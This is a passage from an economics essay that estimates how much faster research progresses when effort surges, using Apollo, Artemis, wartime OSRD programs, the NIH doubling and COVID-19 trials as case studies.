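
| First landing without the surge | NASA's whole budget, k = 8 | Apollo from 1961, k = 11 | Apollo from 1960, k = 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 1985 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 2000 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 2028 | 1.01 | 0.87 | 0.52 |

*Implied λ, calculated with peak effort and a constant baseline.*

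If the Moon landing would otherwise have come in 1975, using each year's actual spending instead of the peak raises the estimate of λ from 0.22 to 0.26. If it would have come in 1985, the estimate rises from 0.44 to 0.51. A surge factor of 3, which allows for military missile work, gives a λ of about 0.5 for 1975 and almost 1 for 1985.

Costs narrow the range for λ a little. If λ were 0.3 and spending had stayed at its 1961 level, the United States would have reached the Moon in 1976 after spending about $4.6 billion. The Saturn V alone cost $6.6 billion, the main spacecraft $3.8 billion and the lander $2.4 billion. Some of that money paid for later flights, and a slower program might have managed with smaller rockets, but $4.6 billion still seems too little. With λ at 0.6, the total would be about $8.8 billion, which is still low but more plausible. Assuming a constant budget, this suggests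 that λ is at least about 0.4.

Artemis, NASA's current program to return people to the Moon, is the only other crewed landing effort with public accounts. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, estimates that Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to its first landing, and projects that Artemis will cost about $105 billion from 2017 to its first landing, planned for 2028. Apollo spent 3.7 times as much per year and took 8.2 years instead of 11, which gives a λ of 0.22. But Artemis inherited a capsule and a rocket already in development in 2017. If we start from fiscal 2008 and add the $34 billion those two projects had cost by 2019, Artemis takes 20 years and λ is about 0.55.

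Neither figure is a clean estimate, because Apollo and Artemis differ in more than speed. Artemis started with fifty years of better electronics and proof that a landing was possible, which should have made it faster. But it also has a larger goal, establishing a lasting base, and a smaller budget. These differences bias the estimates in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

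A λ between 0.4 and 0.7 for all inputs together seems most reasonable, with medium confidence in the spending figures and low confidence in the date. This range includes the 0.6 that Davidson and Houlden use for AI research and is higher than the values the Manhattan Project suggests if fission research would otherwise have stayed at its 1941 level. Trammell's model predicts such a difference, since Apollo's surge was far smaller and would have wasted less effort above the ceiling. But Apollo's engineers also faced few scientific unknowns, which alone could explain the higher value.

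### Effects on the rest of the economy

Politicians often cite Apollo as evidence that big research programs make the whole economy more productive. Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley tested this with data on American manufacturing from 1947 to 1992. A simple comparison of places with and without NASA contracts would mislead, because NASA chose companies that were already good at the relevant technology and might have grown anyway.

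They avoided this problem by using declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space program to define space technology. They measured how closely the wording of American patents from before 1958 matched the reports, which identified the industries in each county that had been working on similar technology before NASA existed. They then compared how those industries changed after 1958 with the changes in other industries and in counties with less of the relevant technology. Their sample covered 86 urban counties and 19 industries, and growth before 1958 was about the same in the two groups.

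Employment, capital and value added (sales minus the cost of purchased materials) at companies in the favored places rose by 35 to 50 percent relative to other places, Kantor says in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025). But the companies did not become more productive. The 2023 version of the study estimated an effect on productivity slightly below zero and found no gains for other industries in the same county. Productivity had still not improved by the early 1990s, although enough time had passed for slow benefits to appear.

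Each dollar of NASA spending raised local output by about $0.30, compared with $0.60 to $0.80 for government spending in general, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches. The 2023 version put the figure at $1.60, which would have made Apollo about as good for local output as other spending. The published article, *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), describes the program's economic effects as only modest. The fivefold change between versions is a reason for caution about the exact number, but neither version found signs of wider productivity gains.

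The study covers contractors in manufacturing, so it leaves out discoveries by universities and NASA's own laboratories, as well as benefits in services or in other countries. Its productivity measure relies on revenue, which can miss improvements in quality. The study presents its spillover estimates as lower bounds.

Spillovers are a separate question from speed, because they concern how much the work helps other industries. A program could have a λ of 1 and no spillovers. Kantor attributes the missing spillovers to Apollo having combined existing ideas and sped up their development without adding much new knowledge. That explanation is compatible with a large saving of time, but it counts against the assumption in some growth models that a surge of research in one sector raises productivity in the others.

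## What did the rest of America's wartime research effort yield?

The atomic bomb and the Moon landing each had a single goal, so each gives one uncertain estimate of λ. The agency that ran American fission research before the Army took over also paid for dozens of other crash programs, in fields from radar to malaria. Some fields received far more money than others, so economists can compare results across fields, which they can't do with a single project.

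### An agency for dozens of problems

On June 12, 1940, Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, proposed to President Roosevelt that civilian scientists work on weapons. Roosevelt set up a National Defense Research Committee that month. A year later he made it part of the new Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered medicine and paid for development as well as research. According to Gross and Sampat, the agency's budget rose from $6.2 million in its first fiscal year to $39.6 million in its second and $142.5 million in its third, a 23-fold increase in two years. It eventually spent $536 million, which they estimate was ten to a hundred times what the federal government had previously invested in research.

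The supply of scientists could not grow as fast as funding. By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, OSRD's work already involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists. Most of the later money must have gone to equipment, prototypes, engineers and less experienced staff. OSRD's leaders found scientists scarcer than funds, so a surge factor based on funding overstates how much the research workforce grew.

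OSRD divided its money very unevenly. From 1943 on, it authorized $104.5 million for radar and $85.2 million for rockets, but only $2.5 million for its panel on applied mathematics. Its medical research received $24.7 million in total. MIT, Caltech and Harvard received 46 percent of all contract money, because Bush's staff chose contractors for speed and quality and did not try to spread the work around.

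Ideas for weapons research came from OSRD's own scientists, the armed forces and Allied governments. A committee voted on them every week, and Bush made the final decision. In medicine, laboratories sent in proposals and panels of outside researchers graded them. Bush required first that a project help win the current war, so he put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, which he saw as weapons for a later war.

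OSRD could review a project within a week, and contractors usually started work weeks or months before signing a contract. Contracts named a problem to investigate rather than a product to deliver. They often ran for only six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. These procedures save time at any level of funding, so they inflate the implied λ.

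The Manhattan Project made one product for one customer and spent most of its money on plants. OSRD mainly bought research and small production runs, and left mass production to industry. It had many users across the armed forces, some of whom had to change how they fought before a new device was useful. Its scientists went to the front to install equipment, train operators and find out what had gone wrong. By the time OSRD handed its fission work to the Army in May 1943, it had spent about $19 million on that work, less than the $28 million it had spent on radar.

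### Radar

Radar finds distant objects by bouncing radio waves off them. The basic physics was well known before the war, but microwave radar, which uses very high frequencies, was still too primitive for military use. In the autumn of 1940 a British mission brought the United States the cavity magnetron, a device that produces powerful microwaves. OSRD's predecessor opened the Radiation Laboratory at MIT on November 10 with about 20 scientists. By January they were testing radar sets from the roofs of MIT buildings, and in February the Army asked for experimental sets for its aircraft.

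The laboratory grew to nearly 4,000 people and supported work on more than 100 radar systems. Its staff improved one basic technology step by step, whereas the bomb's designers tried several competing approaches at once. Officials considered dividing the work among several universities because the laboratory was becoming too large to run efficiently. They decided that splitting it would do more harm, since the parts of a radar system depend on each other.

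*America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020), a study of the agency's long-run effects, cites MIT's 1946 claim that five years of wartime work had advanced knowledge of radar by 25 years. That claim and the laboratory's growth together imply a value for λ.

| Time the same progress would have taken | 20 people before the surge, k = 200 | 100 people, k = 40 | 400 people, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
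| 10 years | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 15 years | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 25 years | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

*Calculated from the formula for implied λ, with a peak staff of 4,000 and a program lasting five years.*

The baseline of 20 covers only the laboratory's first staff. The Navy, the Army and a private laboratory had been experimenting with radio detection before the war, and the larger baselines are guesses at how much to add for that work. The figure of 25 years is MIT's own assessment of its work, and the true figure could easily be half that. Part of the time saved came from the magnetron, which the Americans did not have to develop. However, staff numbers took years to reach their peak, which makes the values in the table too low. A value between 0.2 and 0.5 seems reasonable, with low confidence.

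Research was also a small share of radar's cost, as it was of the bomb's. OSRD's radar contracts came to $156.9 million, while the armed forces bought over $3 billion of radar and $300 million of equipment for jamming enemy radar. Research was about 5 percent of the total.

### Penicillin and malaria

OSRD's medical programs were much smaller, and their organization varied with the problem.

| Program | Contracts | OSRD money | Organization | Result by 1945 |
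|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural penicillin | 36 | $2.4 million | companies shared methods and paid for their own production work | mass production |
| Synthetic penicillin | 18 | $0.4 million | companies and universities attempted the synthesis in parallel | no usable process |
| Malaria | 78 | $4.8 million | many teams tested different compounds | an existing drug, proved safe, and a new one too late for the war |

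*Figures from Gross and Sampat. They leave out what companies spent themselves.*

The Scottish physician Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that a mold produced a substance that stopped bacteria from growing. Ten years later, an Oxford laboratory led by Howard Florey purified the substance, penicillin, but could not make enough for human tests. Florey came to the United States for help in 1941. A Department of Agriculture laboratory worked on getting more penicillin out of the mold, while OSRD's medical committee persuaded reluctant drug companies to take part and arranged clinical tests on more than 10,000 patients.

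Monthly penicillin output rose from 10 million units in 1941 to 40 million in 1942, 117.5 billion in June 1944 and nearly 650 billion in June 1945. One patient needed about a million units, so monthly production went from enough for 10 people to enough for 650,000. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1. Gross and Sampat also give a figure of 425 million units for December 1943, and say that by 1943 there was enough for Allied troops and civilians. These claims can't both be right, because 425 million units would have treated only about 425 patients.

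These figures are weak evidence about λ. Output rose mostly because companies built factories, and two thirds of OSRD's money for natural penicillin went to one hospital for clinical testing. The fall in price is a better measure of the technology, but it would have to be compared with spending that includes the companies' own.

The attempt to synthesize penicillin shows that parallel approaches can hinder each other, whereas Scherer's models assume that each succeeds or fails independently. Companies were reportedly slower to invest in factories that grew penicillin from mold because chemists might soon make it artificially. The chemists, some of whom had promised results in months, also had trouble getting enough natural penicillin for their experiments. OSRD ended the synthesis program once natural penicillin was plentiful, though what the chemists had learned helped others develop partly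 synthetic penicillins in the 1950s.

OSRD's search for new malaria drugs found very good ones but did not protect soldiers any sooner. Malaria looks like an ideal problem for parallel work, because separate teams can test separate compounds, and OSRD supported research or tests on more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. But the drug that protected soldiers was atabrine, which German chemists had developed before the war. OSRD established in 1943 that atabrine was safe and effective, and malaria among the troops fell sharply by 1944. The search did produce chloroquine, which came too late for the fighting but was a major treatment for decades afterwards.

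### Wartime funding and later patents

To measure the effects across all fields, Gross and Sampat collected the records of 2,254 OSRD contracts with 461 contractors. They identified 3,137 patented inventions from this work and linked them to American patents from before and after the war. At the wartime peak, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

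They divided the country into clusters, each consisting of one technology area in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT and Harvard. For each cluster they calculated the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that OSRD had funded. They then estimated, for 1930 to 1970,

ln(patents in year t) = b_t × ln(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect

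The cluster effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes national changes from year to year. With these removed, b_t shows whether clusters with a larger OSRD share pulled ahead of the others in year t. The logarithm excludes clusters without OSRD patents, so a second version sorts the funded clusters into four groups by OSRD share and compares each group with the clusters that had none.

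Before 1940, patenting followed the same trend in clusters that would later have large and small OSRD shares. The more heavily funded clusters jumped ahead during the war, fell back briefly when it ended, and then steadily widened their lead. Gross and Sampat report that clusters with twice the OSRD share produced 20 percent more patents a year by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. By 1970, the most heavily funded quarter of clusters produced 40 to 60 percent more patents than unfunded ones. The result holds when they leave out the states with the most OSRD inventions or weight patents by how often later patents cite them.

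The figure of 30 percent more patents for each doubling is probably a little too high. It appears to come from reading a coefficient of about 0.3 directly as a percentage, but in this equation a doubling multiplies patents by 2^0.3, a rise of 23 percent. The paper's five-year averages for 1965 to 1970 are lower still, with coefficients of 0.22 for patents without government funding and 0.19 for company patents. These mean rises of 17 and 14 percent for each doubling.

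The gains came entirely from the 5 percent of counties that had produced the most patents in the 1930s, and mainly from electrical and electronic technology. In Middlesex County, communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell back to about their prewar level, and by 1965 were more than ten times that level. Clusters with little OSRD money lost ground after the war, so part of the gap may come from inventors and companies moving their work to the clusters that received more.

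Comparing the United States with other countries solves part of this problem, because research that moves from one American county to another does not change the national total. In the quarter of technologies with the largest OSRD shares, American patenting after the war rose over 40 percent relative to Britain and France. Among patents filed in the United States, the gap that opened between American and foreign inventors was much larger. But Britain and France were recovering from a war fought on or over their own territory, and American patenting may have declined slightly in the least funded fields. The evidence that OSRD changed the direction of American invention is stronger than the evidence that it raised the total.

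### Why the effects lasted

Gross and Sampat tested several explanations for why the effects were still growing 25 years after the agency closed. Neither patents that cited OSRD's inventions nor the companies that had worked for it accounted for the growth. They also argue that later government research did not, because the estimates barely changed when they controlled for the government-funded share of each cluster's postwar patents, and were similar in clusters where that share was high and where it was low.

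They conclude that wartime research led to clustering, in which companies gain from being near others in the same business. New companies appeared, and existing ones moved in from other places or other fields. Patents cited local work more often, and the largest local patent holder's share of local patents fell. Electronics companies and jobs were also later more common in counties where OSRD had funded related research, but the job figures are only from 1980 and don't cover conditions in those counties before the war.

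The argument that postwar government support doesn't explain the clusters' growth is less secure than the rest. Government-funded patents also grew faster in the heavily funded clusters, and nearly all of that growth came from the military. Patent counts don't capture military purchases either. A company that sold radar sets to the Air Force in the 1950s could pay for its own research out of the profits, and its patents would appear to be privately funded.

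### From patents to λ

The 30 percent figure is not an estimate of λ, because it is based on OSRD's share of patents, which measures the output of wartime research rather than the effort put into it. That share also cannot exceed 100 percent. OSRD funded 45.5 percent of wartime communications patents in Middlesex County, so its share there could double only once. The 30 percent effect therefore cannot be extended to a hundredfold increase in effort.

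The long delay also makes λ harder to estimate, because λ describes the immediate response to more effort. The brief fall in patents after the war fits the slump that Jones's equation predicts when a surge ends. The equation can explain the later takeoff only if research effort rose again, and the arrival of new companies suggests that it did. So the study mostly measures how one surge attracted later effort, which Jones's equation does not explain because it takes effort as given.

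The war years come closer to a test. If government research spending rose 10 to 100 times while the government-funded share of patents rose five times, the implied λ is between 0.35 and 0.70. But patent grants fell 31 percent from the 1930s to the 1940s. If filings fell as much, the number of government-funded patents rose only about 3.5 times, and the implied λ is between 0.27 and 0.54.

Even this range is probably too high. OSRD required contractors to report every invention, and the government could file for a patent if the contractor did not. Federal research before the war was mostly in agriculture, which probably produced fewer patents per dollar. Counting patents also gives a minor circuit the same weight as a new kind of radar. For NASA, the same method gave a λ of 1.2 while spending rose and near zero while it fell, so the plausible result here may be partly luck.

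The fall in total patents also suggests that the surge drew researchers away from other work. OSRD asked companies to take their best people off their own problems. Wartime secrecy and conscription would also have reduced patenting, so the fall doesn't measure how much the country gave up, but some of the gains in radar and medicine came at the expense of other research.

### Where the wartime model applies

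Gross and Sampat (2020), in *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, note that people have cited the wartime effort as a model for problems as varied as artificial intelligence and clean energy. Most of these appeals are to the Manhattan Project. In their later history of OSRD, Gross and Sampat argue that the agency as a whole is often the better comparison, because most modern problems have many parts and many users, whereas the bomb had one specification and one buyer.

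They think the model suits acute crises best, when losses mount quickly and many problems need research at once. Like Scherer, they favor trying several approaches at once when a solution is urgent and uncertain, and trying them one after another when each attempt teaches researchers a lot about the next, as with radar. They believe the response to COVID-19 would have benefited from a similar agency to coordinate work beyond vaccines.

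Climate change fits less well. Private companies and households would have to adopt the results and replace equipment they already own, and governments with conflicting interests would have to cooperate. OSRD's customers were all in the military, which could order its members to use a new device. The agency also drew on decades of existing science. James Conant, Harvard's president and one of the agency's leaders, wrote that basic research has to come before the crisis. Bush warned against carrying wartime methods into peacetime, partly because he and other conservatives disliked government directing research.

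Much of what historians know about how well OSRD worked comes from the people who ran it. Gross and Sampat advise caution with these accounts because some of the writers were campaigning over postwar science policy at the time. The contract and patent records avoid that problem, but they cannot show how long radar or penicillin would have taken without the agency.

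## Did fast increases in cancer, energy, health and COVID-19 research raise output in proportion?

Since World War II, governments have usually tried to speed up research by raising the budget of a whole field. A field has no single end point like the Trinity test or the Moon landing, so the evidence for most of these surges has to come from yearly output.

| Surge | Research input before and at the peak | Surge factor k | Output measure | Implied λ |
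|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, from 1971 | National Cancer Institute budget, from about $230 million to $690 million a year | about 2.2 after inflation | new drugs, deaths | cannot be calculated |
| Energy, from 1973 | federal energy research budget, roughly tripled by about 1980 | about 3 after inflation | patents | cannot be calculated |
| Health, 1998–2003 | National Institutes of Health budget, from $14 billion to $27 billion a year | 1.7 after inflation | scientific papers | close to 0, with a wide margin |
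| COVID-19 vaccines, 2020 | perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year, then billions | 100 to 1,000, a guess | time to the first vaccine | 0.2 to 0.5, low confidence |

*The cancer and energy figures are rounded.*

The first three surges were small next to the wartime ones, which makes λ hard to estimate. A 66 percent rise in effort speeds up progress by 11 percent if λ is 0.2 and by 36 percent if it is 0.6. Few measures of scientific output are good enough to distinguish the two.

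### Cancer and energy in the 1970s

In January 1971 President Richard Nixon called for the kind of effort against cancer that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon. He signed the National Cancer Act that December, and the National Cancer Institute's budget roughly tripled by fiscal 1975, though inflation offset a good part of the increase.

Deaths are a poor measure of success, though the most obvious one. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising for two decades after the National Cancer Act of 1971 and began to fall only after 1991. Smoking explains much of both the rise and the fall, because lung cancer appears decades after people start smoking.

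New drugs are a more direct measure of what the money bought. *The effects on clinical trial activity of direct funding and taxation policy*, a review of government policies, includes an estimate that a sustained 10 percent increase in funding for a disease brings 3 to 6 percent more drugs into phase I trials, the first tests in people. If that elasticity of 0.3 to 0.6 held for the cancer surge, a budget 2.2 times as large would have brought 27 to 60 percent more drugs into first trials. The effect takes up to 12 years to appear. These figures include drugs that later fail, and the reviewers found no clear effect on the later trials that show whether a drug works.

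The oil shock of October 1973 started the surge in energy research, which ended in the 1980s when oil became cheap again and Congress cut the budget by more than half. Much of the money had gone into demonstration plants, which were counted as research although most of the work was construction. In 1983 Congress abandoned one of the best known, a breeder reactor on the Clinch River in Tennessee.

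Nemet and Kammen (2007), in *US energy research and development*, found that energy patents and research spending moved together, notably in wind and solar power. Their evidence comes largely from a period of decline. American companies halved their energy research between 1991 and 2003, according to ACCESS Magazine's *Incredible Shrinking Energy R&D Budget*. A fall in effort could in principle be as useful as a rise for estimating λ. However, expensive oil both attracts research money and makes new energy inventions more worth patenting, so the correlation probably overstates the effect of spending on patents.

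Nemet and Kammen also concluded, partly by comparing energy with earlier public programs, that the country could feasibly raise energy research five- to tenfold. Those programs show that Congress can fund such an increase, but the next surge showed that finding the researchers is harder.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of basic research in biology and medicine, rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, calculated a real increase of 76 percent using consumer prices, but only 66 percent using a biomedical research cost index. The real increase over the previous decade was 40 percent using consumer prices.

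The number of researchers grew much less. Postdocs, the junior scientists with doctorates who do much of the laboratory work, increased by 18 percent in biology, and full-time senior faculty in the life sciences increased by 13 percent. The NIH's standard grants to individual scientists grew at a similar pace.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
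| Awards | 6,266 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Share of applications that won | 31% | 30% | 21% |

*Added up from Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for first-time and experienced applicants.*

Real spending rose 66 percent while the number of awards rose 19 percent. Much of the remaining increase in spending went into larger grants. Larger grants can pay for better equipment and more assistants, so the money may not have been wasted, but a surge factor based on spending clearly overstates the increase in research labor.

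Any effect on output is hard to find. Frederick Sachs, writing in The Scientist in 2007, noted that American laboratories' biomedical publications kept growing at a steady rate after 1999. Biology and medicine's share of American scientific articles did not rise between 1995 and 2005, though their share of the money for basic research did. Freeman and Van Reenen cite a study by Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren that compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with scientists who narrowly missed one. Winning raised their output only a little, perhaps because many of those who missed out found money elsewhere.

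Publications never accelerated, which taken literally implies a λ of zero, but the evidence is too imprecise to support that exact value. If the budget had kept growing at its earlier pace, it would have risen about 18 percent, so the surge raised it about 49 percent above that trend. With λ at 0.4, that would mean 17 percent more papers by the fifth year, or roughly 3 percent a year above the trend. With λ at 0.2, it would mean less than 2 percent a year, which could easily be missed in a count of papers. A λ as high as 0.6 would have produced 27 percent more papers, which would probably have been noticeable. The count also ignores quality, and the NIH isn't the only funder of biomedical research, so total effort rose by less than its budget did.

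Most scientists believe the doubling increased knowledge. Freeman and Van Reenen accept that nobody knows what would have happened without it, but they think a slower increase would have achieved more.

They argue this with a model that economists use for investment in factories. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 5 percent leave each year, so it needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To grow to 1,500 in five years, it needs 150 newcomers in the first year and 170 in the fifth. After that it needs only 75 a year, so more than half of the openings for young scientists disappear at once. Spreading the growth over twenty years takes between 75 and 99 newcomers a year. If disruption rises with the square of the yearly growth, as many models assume, growing over five years causes four times as much total disruption as growing over twenty.

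Something close to this happened after 2003, when the NIH budget stopped keeping up with inflation. The agency gave out fewer standard grants in 2006 than in 1998, although more people applied. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Freeman and Van Reenen describe researchers responding to worse odds by writing more proposals, which took time from research. They write that the cuts "largely undid" the extra funding, but by their own figures real spending in 2007 was 10.9 percent below its 2004 peak, so roughly three quarters of the increase remained. The harm came from the stop in growth, because laboratories had hired expecting it to continue.

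### Why money can rise faster than research

Training a scientist takes many years, so a sudden increase in funding has to compete for existing scientists. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used survey data on pay to show that a significant fraction of extra federal research spending goes into higher wages. The effect was strongest in defense-related occupations, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that conventional estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. Higher wages also make research more expensive for companies that receive no federal money, so a surge in government funding can reduce the research they do.

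As with hurried company projects, rising wages make estimates of λ based on spending too low. Suppose a field spends its whole budget on salaries. If its budget doubles and salaries rise 26 percent, it can employ only 59 percent more researchers. With a true λ of 0.6, progress speeds up by 32 percent. Comparing that speedup with the doubled budget would give a λ of only 0.4.

A single country can avoid some of this by recruiting abroad. Many of the extra postdocs during the NIH doubling came from other countries, and about half of the foreign-born ones had earned their doctorates outside the United States. When the whole world increases research on the same subject, as it did in 2020, the extra people have to come from other fields.

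Scientists become less effective when they change fields. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* (2025) describes an analysis of more than 25 million papers and 1.7 million American patents by a team led by Dashun Wang and Benjamin Jones. The team measured how far each paper departed from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals it cited with those the author usually cited. Of the papers closest to the author's earlier work, 7.4 percent were among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2 percent of the papers furthest from it. The team calls this difference the pivot penalty, and found it in nearly every field and at every stage of a career.

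The penalty can explain much of the loss that λ measures. Suppose a field with 100 specialists grows tenfold by taking in 900 newcomers, each of whom achieves 30 percent as much as a specialist, which is the ratio of 2.2 to 7.4. The field then has the equivalent of 370 specialists, which implies a λ of 0.57 even if nobody duplicates anybody's work. In a hundredfold surge the same penalty gives 0.74, because it reduces each newcomer's work by a fixed proportion, which matters less on λ's logarithmic scale as the surge grows. But a larger surge probably has to recruit people from more distant fields, for whom the penalty is larger.

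The 30 percent figure probably overstates the penalty. The gap was smaller when the team compared papers by the same researcher, and citations favor work that a field already recognizes. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer praised the data but noted other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. Newcomers also learn, so the penalty should shrink over a program lasting several years.

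Funding can persuade scientists to change topics, but even a small change takes a lot of it. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found this by studying how researchers responded when the NIH invited proposals on particular topics. An earlier version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a change of one standard deviation, which is not large, takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Targeted grants did attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the cost. Myers wrote in LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) that, among applicants with equally good proposals, winners published more than losers, and more on the NIH's chosen topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. A five-year surge may therefore have little lasting effect on the researchers it recruits,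 unlike the wartime contracts, which seem to have built up local industries that kept growing on their own.

### The wait for higher productivity

Papers and patents are steps toward better products and cheaper production, which can take much longer. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, measured this delay for the United States as a whole. They examined the postwar budgets of five agencies (the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the NIH and the National Science Foundation) and the recorded reasons for each large change. They excluded increases that Congress made because the economy was weak, since these would distort the comparison. According to Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, they identified 218 large changes, and including all of them gives similar results.

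Business productivity rises slowly after an increase in nondefense research funding, and the gain becomes clear only after 8 to 15 years. An increase that adds 1 percent to the stock of government R&D capital (total past research spending, with older spending counted for less) eventually raises productivity by about 0.2 percent. Fieldhouse and Mertens calculate that nondefense research has returned 140 to 210 percent, far more than public infrastructure. They find little sign of a lasting gain from defense research within 15 years, possibly because secrecy limits who can use the results or because most of the money goes to developing particular products.

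The 0.2 describes the final effect on the level of productivity, so it is not a λ, but it can be compared with r. Government R&D capital has averaged 6.6 percent of GDP since the war and business R&D capital 6.3 percent, so 1 percent more government capital raises the total by about 0.5 percent. Dividing 0.2 by 0.5 gives an r of about 0.4. Part of the productivity gain is indirect, because states and cities also build more schools, roads and power systems after such increases. The direct effect alone is about 0.11 percent, which gives an r of about 0.2. Estimates of r from gradual growth in the American economy were 0.25 to 0.32, between these two values.

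This rough comparison leaves out research done abroad and any extra research by companies. Still, increases in public research budgets seem to have eventually produced about as much as one would expect from steady growth. The increases were mostly modest, though, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a hundredfold jump.

The rise in productivity is puzzling because most of the extra nondefense money went to NASA, followed by the NIH, yet Kantor and Whalley found no productivity gains among the manufacturers who worked on Apollo. Both findings can be right if the benefits reached companies far from NASA's contractors, or came from its research rather than its hardware. Officials may also raise budgets when progress in a field already looks likely, in which case productivity would have risen somewhat without the money.

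With a lag this long, the NIH doubling could not have raised productivity much by 2008, when Freeman and Van Reenen were writing. Its main effect on business should have come between about 2006 and 2018. But scientific papers appear much sooner than products, so the lag doesn't explain why publication didn't accelerate.

### More than a thousand trials in three months

Research on COVID-19 grew from almost nothing in 2020. China published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on January 12. According to *The scientific chaos phase of the great pandemic*, researchers had registered 1,000 clinical trials on COVID-19 after about three months, more than they ever registered for Ebola, MERS and the 2009 H1N1 flu combined. Only 21 of those earlier trials were for MERS, which is caused by a related coronavirus.

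Agarwal and Gaule (2022), in *What Drives Innovation?*, asked how much of this the size of the market could explain. They counted new trials for 75 diseases from 2015 to 2019 and measured each disease's market by the deaths it caused, giving more weight to deaths in rich countries. A disease with a market 1 percent larger had 0.43 percent more trials, so doubling the market brought about 35 percent more. They suggest three reasons why research lags behind need in this way:

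- Good ideas and skilled people are scarce.
- Managers dislike staking a company on one disease.
- Politicians press companies to keep prices low on a drug that everyone needs.

They then applied the same relationship to COVID-19. If 70 percent of the world's people caught the disease and 0.5 percent of them died, they would have expected a market of that size to lead to about 150 trials. Researchers started 1,433 in 2020. Under other assumptions about the death rate and the elasticity, the actual number was 4 to 26 times the expected number.

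Profit alone can't explain the surge in COVID-19 research. Universities, hospitals and other public bodies ran about 70 percent of the COVID-19 trials, and the American government paid less than the market price for vaccines in its advance contracts. Researchers had other motives, such as reputation and a wish to end the lockdowns.

Trials are an input, so these figures measure how quickly research effort can rise, not λ. The speed is still surprising given Goolsbee's finding that the supply of scientists barely responds to money. One reason may be that a simple trial of an existing drug mostly needs doctors and patients, and hospitals had many patients in the spring of 2020.

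Estimates of how much the new trials displaced other work depend on which trials are counted. Agarwal and Gaule found that the total number of trials in phases 1 to 3, the stages before approval, rose by 38 percent in 2020. Their paper *What does Covid-19 research and development response tell about innovation* found that trials for other diseases fell by less than 2 percent. *COVID-19 Pandemic and Trends in Clinical Trials* counts about six times as many trials, and its total rose by only 2 percent, from 1,813 a month to 1,857. Trials for other diseases fell by 150 a month, which offset more than three quarters of the new COVID-19 trials. Lockdowns would have stopped some of that other research anyway, so the broader count overstates the displacement.

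Trial counts don't measure all the harm to other projects. In a survey reported in *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists*, the share of scientists who started no new project rose from 9 percent in 2019 to 27 percent in 2020. Scientists who worked on COVID-19 reported almost no change, so the missing projects were mostly in other subjects. Some of those projects would have produced results years later.

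### Duplicated trials and coordinated ones

*Competing with a pandemic* (2020) describes many of the first thousand or so COVID-19 studies as small, poorly designed and redundant. Small trials can easily miss a real benefit. Suppose a disease kills 25 percent of hospital patients and a drug cuts that to 20 percent. A trial of 100 patients, half of whom get the drug, has about a 9 percent chance of detecting the benefit at the usual standard of proof, while a trial of 4,000 has a 97 percent chance. Forty separate trials of 100 patients use the same number of people and probably cost more, but most of them would report no effect. If the drug were useless, about one of the forty would still show a benefit by chance.

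Researchers can pool small trials afterwards, but only if the trials tested similar doses in similar patients and measured the same outcomes. Coordinating in advance avoids this problem. The RECOVERY trial used one simple protocol in hospitals across Britain and tested several drugs side by side. By June 2020 it had compared more than 2,000 patients who received dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, with more than 4,000 who did not. The drug cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third, and doctors began using it within days.

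RECOVERY was one of 1,433 trials, yet it settled more than hundreds of the others did. Running separate small trials and sharing one protocol give different values of λ. If every new team starts its own small trial, effort can rise a hundredfold with little gain in knowledge. Under a shared protocol, twice as many hospitals can reach an answer in about half the time. How well a surge works therefore depends on whether somebody organizes it, as the wartime research agency did when it arranged penicillin tests on thousands of patients.

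Many of the people who ran the trials were also new to the subject. Only about 12 percent of COVID-19 trials came from organizations that had run a respiratory infection trial before, though these organizations ran about twice as many COVID-19 trials as others of the same size. *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* warns that many people publishing on the disease may have lacked the right background. Wang and Jones's team also found a pivot penalty in 83,000 COVID-19 papers from 2020. The papers had more impact than average, but their impact was lower the further their authors had moved from their earlier work.

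### A vaccine in eleven months

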